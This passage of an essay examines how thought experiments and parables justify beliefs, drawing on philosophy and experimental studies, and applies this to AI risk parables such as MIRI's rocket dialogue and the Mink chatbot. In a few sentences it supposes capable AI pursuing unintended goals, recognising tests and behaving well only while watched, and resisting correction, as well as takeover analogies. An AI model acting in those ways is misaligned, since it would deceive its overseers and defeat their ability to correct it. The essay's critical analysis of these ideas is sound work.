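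Norton agrees with much of this and asks how anyone can do it reliably. In his test case, a rod is cut from a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves behind, and then flies towards the slot at an angle. According to special relativity, moving objects contract in the direction of motion. Seen from the plate, the rod has become shorter and passes through, but seen from the rod, the slot has become shorter, so it seems the rod can't fit. The mistake is to assume that a rod parallel to the slot from one viewpoint is also parallel to it from the other. Most readers want to blame the contraction instead, although the contraction is real. They have participated as Gendler describes and given up the wrong belief.

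This example shows that Gendler's process needs to be checked by an argument, but not that the process is useless. Even if only the premise about perpetual motion justifies the conclusion about the chain, a student might never have thought of that premise without the loop. Norton's claim about justification is compatible with this, but his claim about psychology looks less secure. He acknowledges that the psychological claim is partly a question for experimental psychologists and that a prudent person might leave it open.

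Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in 1964 that thought experiments can change people's concepts. Some of Galileo's thought experiments forced Aristotelians to distinguish average speed from speed at an instant. A runner who starts slowly and finishes fast can be moving faster than her rival at the finish line and still lose the race, so someone who uses "faster" for both kinds of speed will contradict themselves. Kuhn thought people could learn about the world this way without new data, because their old concepts didn't fit the world.

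Judith Thomson did something similar in ethics. In her thought experiment, you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson used the case to distinguish a right to life from a right to whatever one needs to stay alive. A common argument against abortion had treated these as the same right.

Norton replies that plain arguments can change concepts too. Set theorists once assumed that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer implies the other, so mathematicians had to give up the assumption because of an argument that involved no story. Norton adds that many thought experiments change nobody's concepts, so Kuhn's account can't cover all of them.

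According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held view is that people who conduct a thought experiment build a mental model of the situation and let it run. Nancy Nersessian is the view's best-known defender. For example, if a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right, you can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife, without applying any rule of logic you could name. Nersessian thinks that by working on such a model, people learn things about their own ideas that they couldn't learn by applying logical rules to sentences. The encyclopedia says the view's biggest problem is explaining how a model that isn't made of statements can change which statements someone believes.

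Norton finds the approach promising, but he thinks a model is reliable only if it follows a correct pattern, such as "left, middle, right", and that such patterns already amount to a logic. He warns that people can picture things that can't happen. For example, he easily imagines connecting an electric motor to a generator, feeding the current back to the motor, and watching a shiny brass meter show surplus power, though a real machine of this kind would violate the conservation of energy.

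### Williamson on what would be the case

Timothy Williamson treats thought experiments as a kind of everyday reasoning. For example, a driver might say she would have stopped in time if the road had been dry. She is judging a case that never occurred, and she may well be right, because she knows how cars behave.

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson analyses Gettier's cases as an argument with two premises. The first is that a situation like the one Gettier describes is possible. The second is that if it occurred, the person in it would have a justified true belief without having knowledge. Together they imply that justified true belief isn't always knowledge. Norton would expect such an argument, but the reader accepts the second premise by imagining the situation, and needn't derive it from other premises. Williamson sees no need for a special faculty for this, and the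 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his advice that philosophers "should stop talking about intuition".

### What each account implies for a parable

On Norton's account, the story is dispensable once someone has found the argument. It might still be useful, since he accepts that the plain argument may be harder to follow and that pictures can make a result easier to accept. But the details readers remember best usually add no support to the conclusion. Galileo could have used a brick and a pebble instead of two stones, and Yudkowsky could have put the mother in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in a flood instead of a fire, without changing the strength of either argument.

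Bishop's problem also arises here. Yudkowsky and one of his commenters drew nearly opposite lessons from the pebble story, so they got two different arguments from the same story. Someone who says they find the parable convincing therefore also has to say which argument they found in it.

Gendler's account gives the story a larger role, because the story may bring readers to use knowledge they already had. Before reading about the Outcome Pump, someone might think they could specify a rescue in a sentence or two. When the mother flies out of the building in pieces, they notice that they already wanted her in one piece but had never thought to say so. The story works well here because its moral is partly about human wishes, which readers know at first hand. Readers of the sparrow fable also draw on what they know, but that is mostly knowledge about owls rather than AI. The same limit applies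 to mental models and to Williamson's judgments about what would be the case, because readers can work out what happens in a scene only from what they know about the things in it.

A parable can also separate two ideas in the way Kuhn described. Some people use "smart" to mean both skill at reaching goals and good sense about which goals to have. The Pebblesorters may help them tell the two apart, because the Pebblesorters' machines could be brilliant and still build heaps of 8. That removes one reason to be confident that a clever AI would be benign, but it doesn't show what goals a real AI would have.

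None of this adds new facts about how AI systems behave. Norton and Gendler both have the reader start from existing knowledge, but they disagree about what it takes to use it. Only Brown thinks people can learn about nature from a story without drawing on experience, and only from a few thought experiments that reveal laws as general as the law of falling bodies. How a particular training method affects a chatbot is a much narrower question. Yudkowsky and Soares's Mink comes to prefer artificial conversation partners because its authors wrote the story that way. A reader who wants to know whether training could produce such a preference in a real system needs evidence about training, which the story doesn't provide.

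## When judgments about imagined cases are reliable

A reader of the Mink story makes at least two kinds of judgment. One is a prediction about what would happen in the imagined case, such as what a chatbot would come to prefer if its makers trained it to keep people talking. The other is a verdict about how to classify or evaluate what the story describes. Readers give a verdict when they decide that Mink does something terrible, that a character knows a fact, or that the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese.

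Philosophers mostly use imagined cases to get verdicts, and experimenters have spent about twenty years testing how stable those verdicts are. Psychologists have tested predictions, mainly about moving objects. AI risk parables depend more on predictions than on verdicts, so the better-known research on verdicts only partly applies to them.

### How the previous story changes a verdict

Keith Lehrer invented a character called Mr Truetemp to attack reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. In one version, a falling rock rewires the brain of a man named Charles so that he always estimates the temperature correctly. Charles is unaware of the change. He comes to believe, correctly, that his room is at 71 degrees. Lehrer thought that such a man doesn't *know* the temperature, so reliabilism must be false.

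Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) asked undergraduates to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that Charles knows. Students who read his story first gave an average of 2.8. The average was 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemistry professor who learns from a leading journal that two disinfectants make a poisonous gas, and 3.2 among those who had just read about a man with a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads. Students apparently judged Charles by comparison with the person in the previous story. The experimenters argued that a judgment this unstable is poor evidence against reliabilism.

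Their result has not held up well. Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, reported failed replications. In 2023 Ziółkowski and three colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,626 participants and got averages of 3.61 with no earlier story, 3.47 after the chemist and 3.53 after the gambler. Answers did shift when they asked for a yes or no, with 39% saying that Charles knows when they read his story alone and 57% after the gambler. But with a nearly word-for-word copy of Lehrer's story, the order made no significant difference. Order may still matter for some wordings of the case, but the 2008 experiment can't support a general distrust of thought experiments.

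Florian Cova led a wider check on experimental philosophy, the field that tests such judgments by experiment. Twenty teams in eight countries repeated 40 of its studies, and about 70% of the results held up. Most of the studies changed something in the story itself, and these replicated at very high rates. Studies that changed the context or compared different people often failed to replicate. In Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?*, critics of this breakdown object that the project included very few demographic comparisons, and that the types of study also differed in the size of the effects being tested.

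Even so, the pattern is mildly encouraging for anyone who tests a parable by changing its details. If changing a detail changes most readers' verdict, the difference is probably real, though someone still has to decide whether that detail should matter.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Early experiments mostly tested people without philosophical training, and defenders of thought experiments replied that experts might do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this "expertise defense" and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's test of it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups' judgments about equally.

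In a follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read a case called Switch, which is the trolley problem with a runaway boxcar in place of the tram. They also read either Push, in which you shove a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which you pull a lever that drops someone into its path. They rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The average ratings were:

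| Case | Read first | Read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Judgments of Switch changed by far the most, from slightly good to slightly bad. This fits a pattern that *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) identifies in earlier research: order changes verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just judged the act in another case unacceptable.

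The order of the cases changed philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. Half the participants were told to consider other versions of the case and had to wait fifteen seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but order affected them just as much. Specialising in ethics did not help either. Among professors with that specialty, 26% rated the two acts equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit this surprised them, and they still suspect that enough expertise would protect people.

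Wording had a larger effect. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless you act. One wording lets you save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The other describes the same options by how many will die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the wording was about saving people, and 79% did when it was about deaths. The figures for the others were 43% and 83%.

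Some of them may have been reading the options sensibly. David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make the safe option better than saving exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the effect should then have been just as strong in the second case people read, but answers there moved towards an even split.

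A parable is supposed to lead readers from a case to a general claim, so it matters whether the order of cases can also change which principles people accept. The 2012 study suggested that it can. It asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, and 62% endorsed it after one order but 46% after the other. The follow-up found no detectable difference (59% and 62%), but it wasn't a strong test because only 66 of its philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones.

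### How large the shifts are

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that effects like these make moral intuitions unreliable, so nobody should trust one without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that this depends on how often framing changes people's verdicts, which he never calculated. In one of her examples, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. People read versions in which the two are strangers, acquaintances or friends. Of those who began with the strangers, 88% judged the lie worse between friends, compared with 66% of those who began with the friends. From this difference, she estimates a 22% chance that a given person would have answered differently in the other order. Sinnott-Armstrong's own examples of unreliable judgment involve error rates of about 45% or more.

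The same calculation gives mixed results for the philosophers' study. Overall, 24% rated Push and Switch equally in one order and 45% in the other, a 21-point difference that is close to the car example. For philosophers choosing between the disaster programmes, the difference is 47 points. Demaree-Cotton leaves out studies that only ask for a choice, and might leave this one out too. "Modest" therefore fairly describes many order effects, but not every effect of wording.

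Her figure can also be too low. If ten people switch from yes to no and another ten switch from no to yes, the percentages stay the same although twenty people have changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments comparing separate groups can't measure the full extent of the problem. They gave the same people both versions and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence that moral judgments are unreliable.

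Joshua Knobe, an experimental philosopher, draws a different lesson. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe (2020) recalls that many researchers expected verdicts on trolley problems to shift if people first took a test meant to make them more reflective, but the verdicts didn't change. In a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, he describes having three intuitions at once: the safe option is right under one wording of a choice, the risky option is right under the other, and the answer can't differ between them. The intuitions persist, much as an optical illusion does after you know it is one. If he's right, rereading a story more carefully won't remove the conflict, and you need a reason for giving up one of the three.

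### Machery's advice and two replies

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery concludes that philosophers should stop relying on most of their favourite cases. He thinks people judge everyday cases well enough, but that philosophers' cases tend to have features that make judgment unreliable. These cases often describe unusual situations, separate things that normally go together, and mix colourful but irrelevant details with the ones that matter.

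Truetemp illustrates the problem. People who are reliably right about something usually have some idea how they do it, but Charles has none, so experience with ordinary knowers gives little guidance. Machery's advice has a serious drawback, because competing theories often agree about ordinary cases, so only an odd case can tell them apart. He accepts this and thinks philosophers should give up on some of the questions.

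Some useful cases are ordinary, however. If you read the right time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, your belief is true and you had a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say you didn't know the time. Thought experiments vary in how strange they are, and a blanket rule against them would exclude this one needlessly.

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), deny that philosophers treat bare intuitions as evidence. They point out that philosophers usually give reasons for their verdicts. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith believes that the man who will get a job has ten coins in his pocket, because he expects Jones to get it and has counted Jones's coins. Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have ten coins too. Gettier explains that Smith's belief isn't knowledge because it is true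 due to the coins in his own pocket, which he hasn't counted. A survey of how many people share the verdict doesn't address that explanation.

But readers also have to judge whether the explanation is good, and this judgment may be no steadier than the verdict. Cappelen and Deutsch have at least moved the dispute to something people can discuss. Like Norton's account, their reply also makes the story less important, because most of the support for the conclusion would come from the reasons.

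Machery's warning seems to apply to the Pebblesorters, since the story separates intelligence from sensible goals. But Yudkowsky's warning is about what the machine would do, and it would build the same heaps whether or not anyone called it intelligent. Some readers will say that a machine that builds heaps of 8 isn't really intelligent, and Yudkowsky can accept this because it only concerns the meaning of the word.

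### Predicting what would happen

Predictions have an advantage over verdicts because people can often check them. If you predict that a stack of blocks will fall over, you can build it and watch. According to Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, critics such as Robert Cummins and Jonathan Weinberg complain that nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions. You can calibrate a thermometer against one you already trust, but there is no trusted list of correct verdicts about which imagined people have knowledge.

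Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) showed people pictures of block towers and asked whether they would fall. The answers roughly matched those of a computer model that repeatedly runs an approximate simulation of the blocks, with small errors in their positions. The psychologists took this as evidence that people do something similar in their heads.

Imagination can be more accurate than explicit reasoning. Schwartz and Black (1999) asked people which of two glasses, one wide and one narrow, would have to tilt farther before water ran out. The glasses were the same height and filled to the same level. Most people answered wrongly when they tried to reason it out. But when they held a glass, closed their eyes and tilted it until they imagined the water reaching the rim, they correctly tilted the narrow one farther. This supports Gendler's claim that imagining a case can bring out knowledge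 that people can't state.

Many people get other simple problems wrong. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked students to draw the path of a ball after it shoots out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways any more, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) compared this problem with a familiar one governed by the same law of motion, in which water comes out of a curved hose. People did better with the hose, but getting it right didn't help them with the ball, even when they did the two problems one after the other.

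These results fit fairly well with Mach's idea of a store of instinctive knowledge. He thought memory keeps more or less faithful copies of what people have observed, often without their noticing. Most people have watched water leave a hose and have tilted hundreds of glasses, but few have watched a ball leave a spiral tube. Mach also thought instinctive knowledge is mainly negative, so people are better at recognising what can't happen than at saying what must happen. For example, readers are sure Stevin's chain can't slide for ever. When an imagined experiment has no clear result, Mach recommended carrying out a real one.

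### What the parables ask readers to predict

Readers can judge some predictions in AI risk parables from experience. Anyone who knows that owls eat small birds can guess what a grown owl might do to a flock of sparrows. Mr Humman's 40% chance against an International Master is easy to check, since chess players have kept records of wins and losses for decades. The Outcome Pump is unfamiliar, but Yudkowsky states the rules by which it works, so readers can work out how the explosion happens without having seen such a device.

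The predictions that matter most for the morals are harder to make. One is whether a very capable machine would adopt its makers' goals if it understood them. Another is whether a chatbot trained to prolong conversations would come to want conversation or something else that happened to go with it in training. Many readers have used chatbots, but few have trained one, and nobody has seen one become superintelligent. When readers imagine Mink growing more powerful, they probably base its behaviour on what they know about people and animals. They can easily imagine a lonely or obsessive person, which may make Mink's preferences seem either more natural or more absurd than they are.

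A familiar stand-in such as the owl doesn't remove this difficulty. The students who answered the hose problem correctly failed to see that the ball obeyed the same law. Nobody has established that owls and machines obey a common law, so a reader can also go wrong by applying the answer about owls to machines.

Experts are in a somewhat better position, because they can test predictions on existing systems. A researcher could write down what she expects a small chatbot to prefer after a certain kind of training, train it, and keep count of how often she is right. A good record would be a reason to trust her about similar chatbots, and a weaker reason to trust her about Mink.

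The lack of experience also counts against readers who find these stories ridiculous. Mach's sense of what can't happen is some evidence when it comes from a lifetime of handling chains and weights and watching objects fall. Readers who feel sure that no chatbot could come to prefer artificial partners, or that one would, have no comparable experience of how trained minds turn out.

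## Rewriting a parable as premises and a conclusion

Norton thinks anyone can rebuild a thought experiment as an argument. In *Logic, Parables, and Argument*, Govier and Ayers (2012) try the same with parables to find out whether the stories give good reasons for their morals. They don't assume that every story is an argument. But if the best argument anyone can get out of a parable is weak, the story gives readers little reason to believe its moral.

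### The method

The interpreter writes the events of the story as premises and the moral as the conclusion. Some premises are usually missing, so the interpreter adds them, marks each with an asterisk, and should be able to justify each addition from the story's wording or context.

In a well-known Hindu parable, four blind men examine an elephant. One feels a leg and says that the elephant is like a pillar. The others, who have felt the trunk, the belly and the ears, compare it to a club, a jar and a winnowing basket. A passer-by finds them quarrelling and explains that each knows only part of the animal. The teller adds that people who quarrel about God are in the same position. Govier and Ayers turn this into an argument along these lines:

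1. If four blind men each felt a different part of an elephant, they would quarrel about its shape.
2. If they quarrelled, the reason would be that each had felt only one part.
3. People who quarrel about the nature of God are like these men.
4. Therefore, people who quarrel about the nature of God know only some aspects of God.

Nothing here needs an asterisk, because the teller states the comparison in premise 3 outright. The other two premises begin with "if" because the blind men never existed. It would be false to say that they quarrelled, but a reader can still accept a claim about what such men *would* do.

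Govier and Ayers took this device from A. H. Parker's book on the parables of Jesus. Parker thinks a parable describes a situation and leaves readers to use common sense to work out what would follow. Govier and Ayers object that some parables defy common sense. In the parable of the labourers in the vineyard, a landowner pays latecomers as much as the men who worked all day, and people remember the story largely because employers don't behave like that.

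Ronald Munson, who wrote an older logic textbook, would reject this kind of rewriting. He holds that parables only explain or illustrate a point, so looking for reasons in them is a mistake. Govier and Ayers think he is right about some parables and wrong about others. They concede that the elephant parable partly supports him, because its conclusion about God may seem more plausible by itself than with the parable as its support.

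### Fiction, scope and representation

Govier and Ayers find three problems with arguments taken from parables. One is that a story's author doesn't assert that its events happened, while an argument needs premises that someone can accept as true. They think the "if" wording mostly solves this problem.

The scope of the conclusion causes more trouble. Sri Ramakrishna told of a man who wants to smoke and wakes his neighbours at night to ask for a light for his charcoal, although he is holding a lit lantern. The moral is that what a person seeks is close by. As an argument, the parable generalises from this one man to everyone who seeks anything.

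A narrower conclusion is easier to defend. In an African parable reported by the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenabe, a jealous woman poisons her slave's dinner and makes it look more appetising than usual to hide the poison. Her own son eats it and dies. The intended moral is that nobody should try to harm anyone else, but one poisoning gives little support to such a broad rule. The story does show that someone who tries to harm one person may accidentally harm another, though Govier and Ayers point out that this is too obvious to need much of an argument.

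Their remaining problem is representation, the relation by which things in a story stand for things outside it. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Analogy.** The story is about one thing and the moral is about another, and the argument works only if the two are similar in the ways that matter. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the form: B implies C, A is relevantly similar to B, so A implies C. In its example, governments regulate cigarettes, and AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI too.
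- **Instance.** The thing in the story is itself a case of what the moral is about. The Good Samaritan is an instance of someone helping a stranger in need. The danger is that a memorable instance may be untypical.
- **Symbol.** The thing in the story stands for something it need not resemble, as a pen can stand for a writer. In a parable by the playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, three brothers quarrel over which of them has their father's genuine ring, and the rings stand for Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

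Govier and Ayers admit that they don't know how to judge whether one thing properly symbolises another, so they won't call an argument cogent if it depends on such a claim. Analogies are easier to judge, but Govier and Ayers warn that a concrete thing and an abstract one will probably differ in some way that affects the conclusion.

Most AI risk parables work by analogy, with something like an owl or a rocket standing in for AI. Mink, the chatbot in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is closer to an example, because it is an imagined AI and the moral is about AI. Readers don't have to ask whether it resembles an AI, but they still have to ask whether real systems would turn out as Mink does.

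### Wilde's magnet

Oscar Wilde told a story about some steel filings that live near a magnet. A few feel a sudden desire to visit it, and the desire spreads. They argue about whether to go today or tomorrow, and some say it is their duty to go. Meanwhile, they drift closer without noticing. At last they decide to leave at once, and they sweep across and cling to the magnet, certain that they came of their own free will.

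The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges admired the story as a piece of rigorous philosophy. Govier and Ayers are less impressed. Their version of the argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. If steel filings had minds, they could want to visit a magnet and believe that they were going by choice.
2. \*If they moved to the magnet, they would do so because of the laws of magnetism.
3. So filings that believed they were moving of their own free will would be wrong.
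4. \*People are like these filings, because they are physical objects fully subject to physical laws.
5. \*Nothing fully subject to physical laws has free will.
6. \*So people who believe that they have free will are wrong.

The argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Many defenders of free will reject premise 5, and the story gives them no reason to accept it. Wilde's filings would have reached the magnet whatever they said to each other, so their discussion makes no difference. The two sides dispute whether human deliberation makes a difference, but premise 4 takes the answer for granted.

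The parable of the filings does support a more modest conclusion. A creature could feel sure that it was choosing while something else moved it, so feeling free doesn't prove that anyone is free. Govier and Ayers think many parables can support the claim that something is possible. They add that tellers usually want to establish more than that, because a lesson has to apply to a range of cases.

Govier and Ayers conclude that some parables do contain arguments, but that these are rarely cogent. The arguments they found are ordinary analogies, generalisations and deductions with no special narrative form, much as Norton would expect. They also conclude that arguing through stories brings more risk than benefit for anyone trying to find out what is true, because a good story distracts people from checking its logic. Govier reprints the paper in *Pursuing Reason* (2026), and Christopher Tindale's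 introduction restates these findings.

"Rarely" is a judgment about roughly a dozen parables, most of them religious, so it isn't a measured failure rate. The Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man and a Samaritan stops to help, comes out best. Govier and Ayers say its argument isn't obviously a poor one. Readers can judge for themselves that the Samaritan acted well, and the moral doesn't depend on what happens next. AI risk parables mostly need readers to predict how machines will behave, which is harder to do by reflection alone.

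### How abstract a moral to draw

A reader who accepts everything in a story still has to decide how much it covers. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2010), in *Models*, addresses this problem by distinguishing fables from parables. A fable generally states its own moral, while most well-known parables need an interpretation from outside. She is mainly interested in models in physics and economics, which describe imaginary situations in little detail and omit much of what happens in real ones. She had earlier compared such models to fables, but now thinks they are more like parables, because nothing in the model settles what general lesson to take from it.

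In one of Lessing's fables, which Cartwright discusses in earlier work, a marten eats a grouse, and the stated moral is that the weaker are prey to the stronger. Without the moral, a reader might conclude only that martens eat birds. According to Govier and Ayers's account of Cartwright's view, the grouse is an instance of something weaker, and the same relation can look quite different elsewhere. For example, managers can exploit workers who have less power.

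Cartwright asks how anyone knows "which ladder of abstraction to climb and how far up to go." Bostrom calls his sparrow story a fable but doesn't state a moral in it, so by her definition it is a parable. A reader could take any of these lessons from it:

- Sparrows shouldn't raise owls.
- Nobody should bring home a creature much stronger than themselves before learning to control it.
- Nobody should adopt any powerful technology before learning to control it.

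A lesson only about sparrows doesn't help someone who wants to know about machines, and the broadest lesson would have kept people from using fire. Bostrom needs a lesson in between that covers advanced AI but leaves out most other inventions. He can defend such a lesson, but only with facts about AI. The story can also be generalized in other ways. Someone who runs committees might decide that it is about elders who dismiss awkward questions.

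Govier and Ayers doubt that Cartwright's distinction holds everywhere, because many Hindu and Buddhist parables state their morals. In one, a man builds a raft to cross a dangerous river, and the Buddha asks whether he should carry it on his back afterwards. The monks say no, and the Buddha tells them to treat his teachings the same way. Cartwright's question about abstraction remains, because the listeners know what the raft stands for but still have to work out when they no longer need the teachings.

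Varying the story doesn't show which lesson to draw from it either. Cartwright notes that modellers often change their assumptions to see whether the result stays the same, and then infer that it will hold in the real situations they care about. She calls this inference dicey and adds that the variations are usually small. Adding more realistic causes to a model helps somewhat in judging whether its result applies outside the model at all, but it doesn't identify which result to carry over.

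### The rocket dialogue as an argument

MIRI's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is a good test of the method because most of the story is already a debate between Beth and Alfonso. A note at the top connects the dialogue to AI alignment, but the characters never mention AI, so every premise about AI needs an asterisk to show that the dialogue doesn't state it.

Those additions are easy to justify. The two institutes share initials, and Beth's name for the cannonball problem, "tiling positions", is a pun on "tiling agents", MIRI's name for the problem of how an AI could build successors that keep its goals. MIRI also made the comparison openly in an essay, which the Future of Life Institute also published. In that version, an early rocket engineer asks, much as Alfonso does, what circling the Earth has to do with getting to the Moon.

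The full argument might look like this. "Story" marks claims readers accept because they are in the dialogue, "world" marks claims readers can check against real physics and history, and "analogy" marks claims that connect rockets to AI.

| | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If people had rockets but no calculus or theory of gravity, they couldn't plot a path to the Moon, even for a much simplified rocket. | Story |
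| 2 | If they pointed a rocket at the Moon, or at where the Moon was heading, it would miss. | World |
| 3 | If it went badly off course above the air, steering fins wouldn't bring it back. | World |
| 4 | If people can't explain how a plan would work even in a simplified case, and can't correct it on the way, it has almost no chance. | Story |
| 5 | So these people would have almost no chance of landing on the Moon. | From 1–4 |
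| 6 | If they worked out how to make an ideal cannonball circle an airless Earth, they would gain some of the theory they lacked. | World |
| 7 | So they should work on the cannonball if they want to reach the Moon. | From 5 and 6 |
| 8\* | Training an AI to behave well is like pointing a rocket at the Moon: it won't give a very capable AI the goal its makers intended. | Analogy |
| 9\* | Today's methods of correcting AI systems are like steering fins: they will fail on very capable ones. | Analogy |
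| 10\* | Nobody can explain how to aim even a simplified AI at a goal, and a plan without such an explanation is as hopeless for AI as for rockets. | Analogy |
| 11\* | MIRI's simplified problems are like the cannonball: solving them would supply some of the missing theory. | Analogy |
| 12\* | So developers have almost no chance, for now, of aiming a very capable AI at the goal they intend. | From 8–10 |
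| 13\* | So researchers should work on MIRI's simplified problems. | From 11 and 12 |

Premises 1 and 4 both come from the story, but only premise 4 is open to dispute. An author can decide what the characters know, so nobody can dispute that Beth's world lacks calculus. Premise 4 is Beth's opinion about plans. She gives a roughly 0% chance to a plausible-sounding proposal that nobody has refuted, and perhaps 85%, in the best conditions, to one that seems extremely solid. She doesn't say how she got these numbers, and the fact that the story makes her right about the Moon doesn't show that she is right about plans in general.

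Premise 6 seems secure because readers know how physics turned out. Beth doesn't know, and after saying that solving the cannonball problem might teach people something fundamental about how things move in space, she adds, "Or maybe not!" AI researchers don't know how their field will turn out either, so a reader's confidence about cannonballs shouldn't carry over to premise 11.

The argument also needs a premise between 5 and 7 that rules out relying on trial and error. If rocket builders can launch, miss, and launch again, they might find a way to the Moon by fitting curves to their failures, as one reader of the dialogue proposed. Beth's reason for hurrying is that the aiming problem will probably take longer to solve than the others. Another reader supplied a stronger reason by writing extra lines in which the first rocket to miss destroys the Earth and the Moon. The AI version needs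 a similar premise, that a failure with a very capable system could leave nobody able to try again. Yudkowsky believes this, but he has to argue for it elsewhere, because Beth's world would lose only a rocket if a Moon shot missed.

### What would support the analogy

Each of the premises marked "analogy" calls for a different kind of evidence.

To test premise 8, researchers could train AI systems towards a chosen goal and then put them in situations unlike those they trained in. The premise would gain support if the systems often pursued something else, and did so more as they became more capable. Present chatbots follow most everyday instructions, which is some evidence that developers can aim an AI at something without a complete theory. A defender of the premise would reply that this success, like the success of low flights in the parable, might not carry over to harder cases.

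Premise 9 can be tested in the same way, by checking whether retraining, monitoring and shutdown work less well on more capable systems. Fins become less effective with height because they work by pushing against air, which gets thinner. Someone who thinks that corrections to AI will fail should likewise say what those corrections depend on that diminishes as systems become more capable. They may depend on the AI being unable to tell when its overseers are testing it. A more capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, and researchers can look for that directly.

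Premise 10 is that plans fail when nobody understands the principles behind them. The history of engineering gives mixed evidence for this. People ran steam engines for more than a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics. But they could rebuild an engine after it burst, so this example counts against the premise only if AI developers can recover from their mistakes too.

Finally, premise 11 would gain support if solutions to simplified problems gave developers tools that worked on real systems, though much might remain to be done. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon, but notes that it wasn't enough and that many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory. So someone could accept Beth's case for studying cannonballs and still think that most researchers should work on something else.

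Statements 12 and 13 would follow from good evidence for premises 8 to 11 without the rockets, and the rockets don't make them any more likely if that evidence is missing. One defender of the dialogue on LessWrong similarly wrote that Yudkowsky wasn't arguing that AI alignment *is* like the rocket problem, only making clear what it would mean for that to be true, and that readers should then look for evidence about which kind of world they live in. This applies Munson's view of parables to a single case. On this view, the dialogue is useful because the table shows which claims need evidence, but nobody should count the dialogue as part of that evidence.

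### Barnett's objection to analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) accepts that analogies can explain a concept, but complains that people constantly mistake them for arguments and that writers often intend them as arguments. His examples include a comparison by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of an AI takeover to nuclear war, because everybody loses. Another is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's preferred comparison, to an engineered virus that gets harder to contain once it escapes. Barnett thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems, yet leave people feeling that they have a model of how AI will behave.

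Barnett's best example comes from Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, who repeated a comparison she had heard on an art podcast. She said that developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you brought it up. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He thinks the chimpanzee works well for showing that an AI *could* turn on its makers, but he sees no reason to prefer it to the dog for showing that this is likely.

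This agrees with Govier and Ayers's finding that claims of possibility hold up better than general ones. The disagreement seems to be about whether training an AI is more like breeding a dog or bottle-feeding a chimpanzee. People bred dogs for tameness over thousands of years, while a chimpanzee in a human home is still a wild animal. Barnett makes a similar complaint about the popular analogy between evolution and AI training, and asks why writers don't compare training to the way a person learns during one lifetime.

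Barnett also notices a double standard. People worried about AI readily explain what is wrong with comparing it to a toaster or to Google Maps. Cotra herself pointed out that programmers wrote the code for Google Maps, while nobody designs an AI's behaviour that way. Barnett thinks this criticism is fair and wants writers to apply the same rigour to their own favourite analogies.

After making his case, Barnett wrote that he instead expects AIs to be "born directly into our society", where they will fill largely human-shaped roles, work with people and befriend them. A LessWrong commenter replied that this picture is itself an analogy with children, and that it sounds reassuring only because children who grow up among people usually turn out well. The commenter considered a hidden analogy worse than an open one, such as "AI is like a chimpanzee", because readers may mistake a hidden analogy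 for technical reasoning, but can see what to attack in an open one. Barnett answered that he had deliberately offered the passage as a picture and had said so. He then added a line to the post stating that it was not an argument.

The commenter is right that open comparisons are easier to check. That is a reason to state the premise the comparison depends on, as in the rocket table, so it supports Barnett's demand for rigour more than it supports the chimpanzee comparison.

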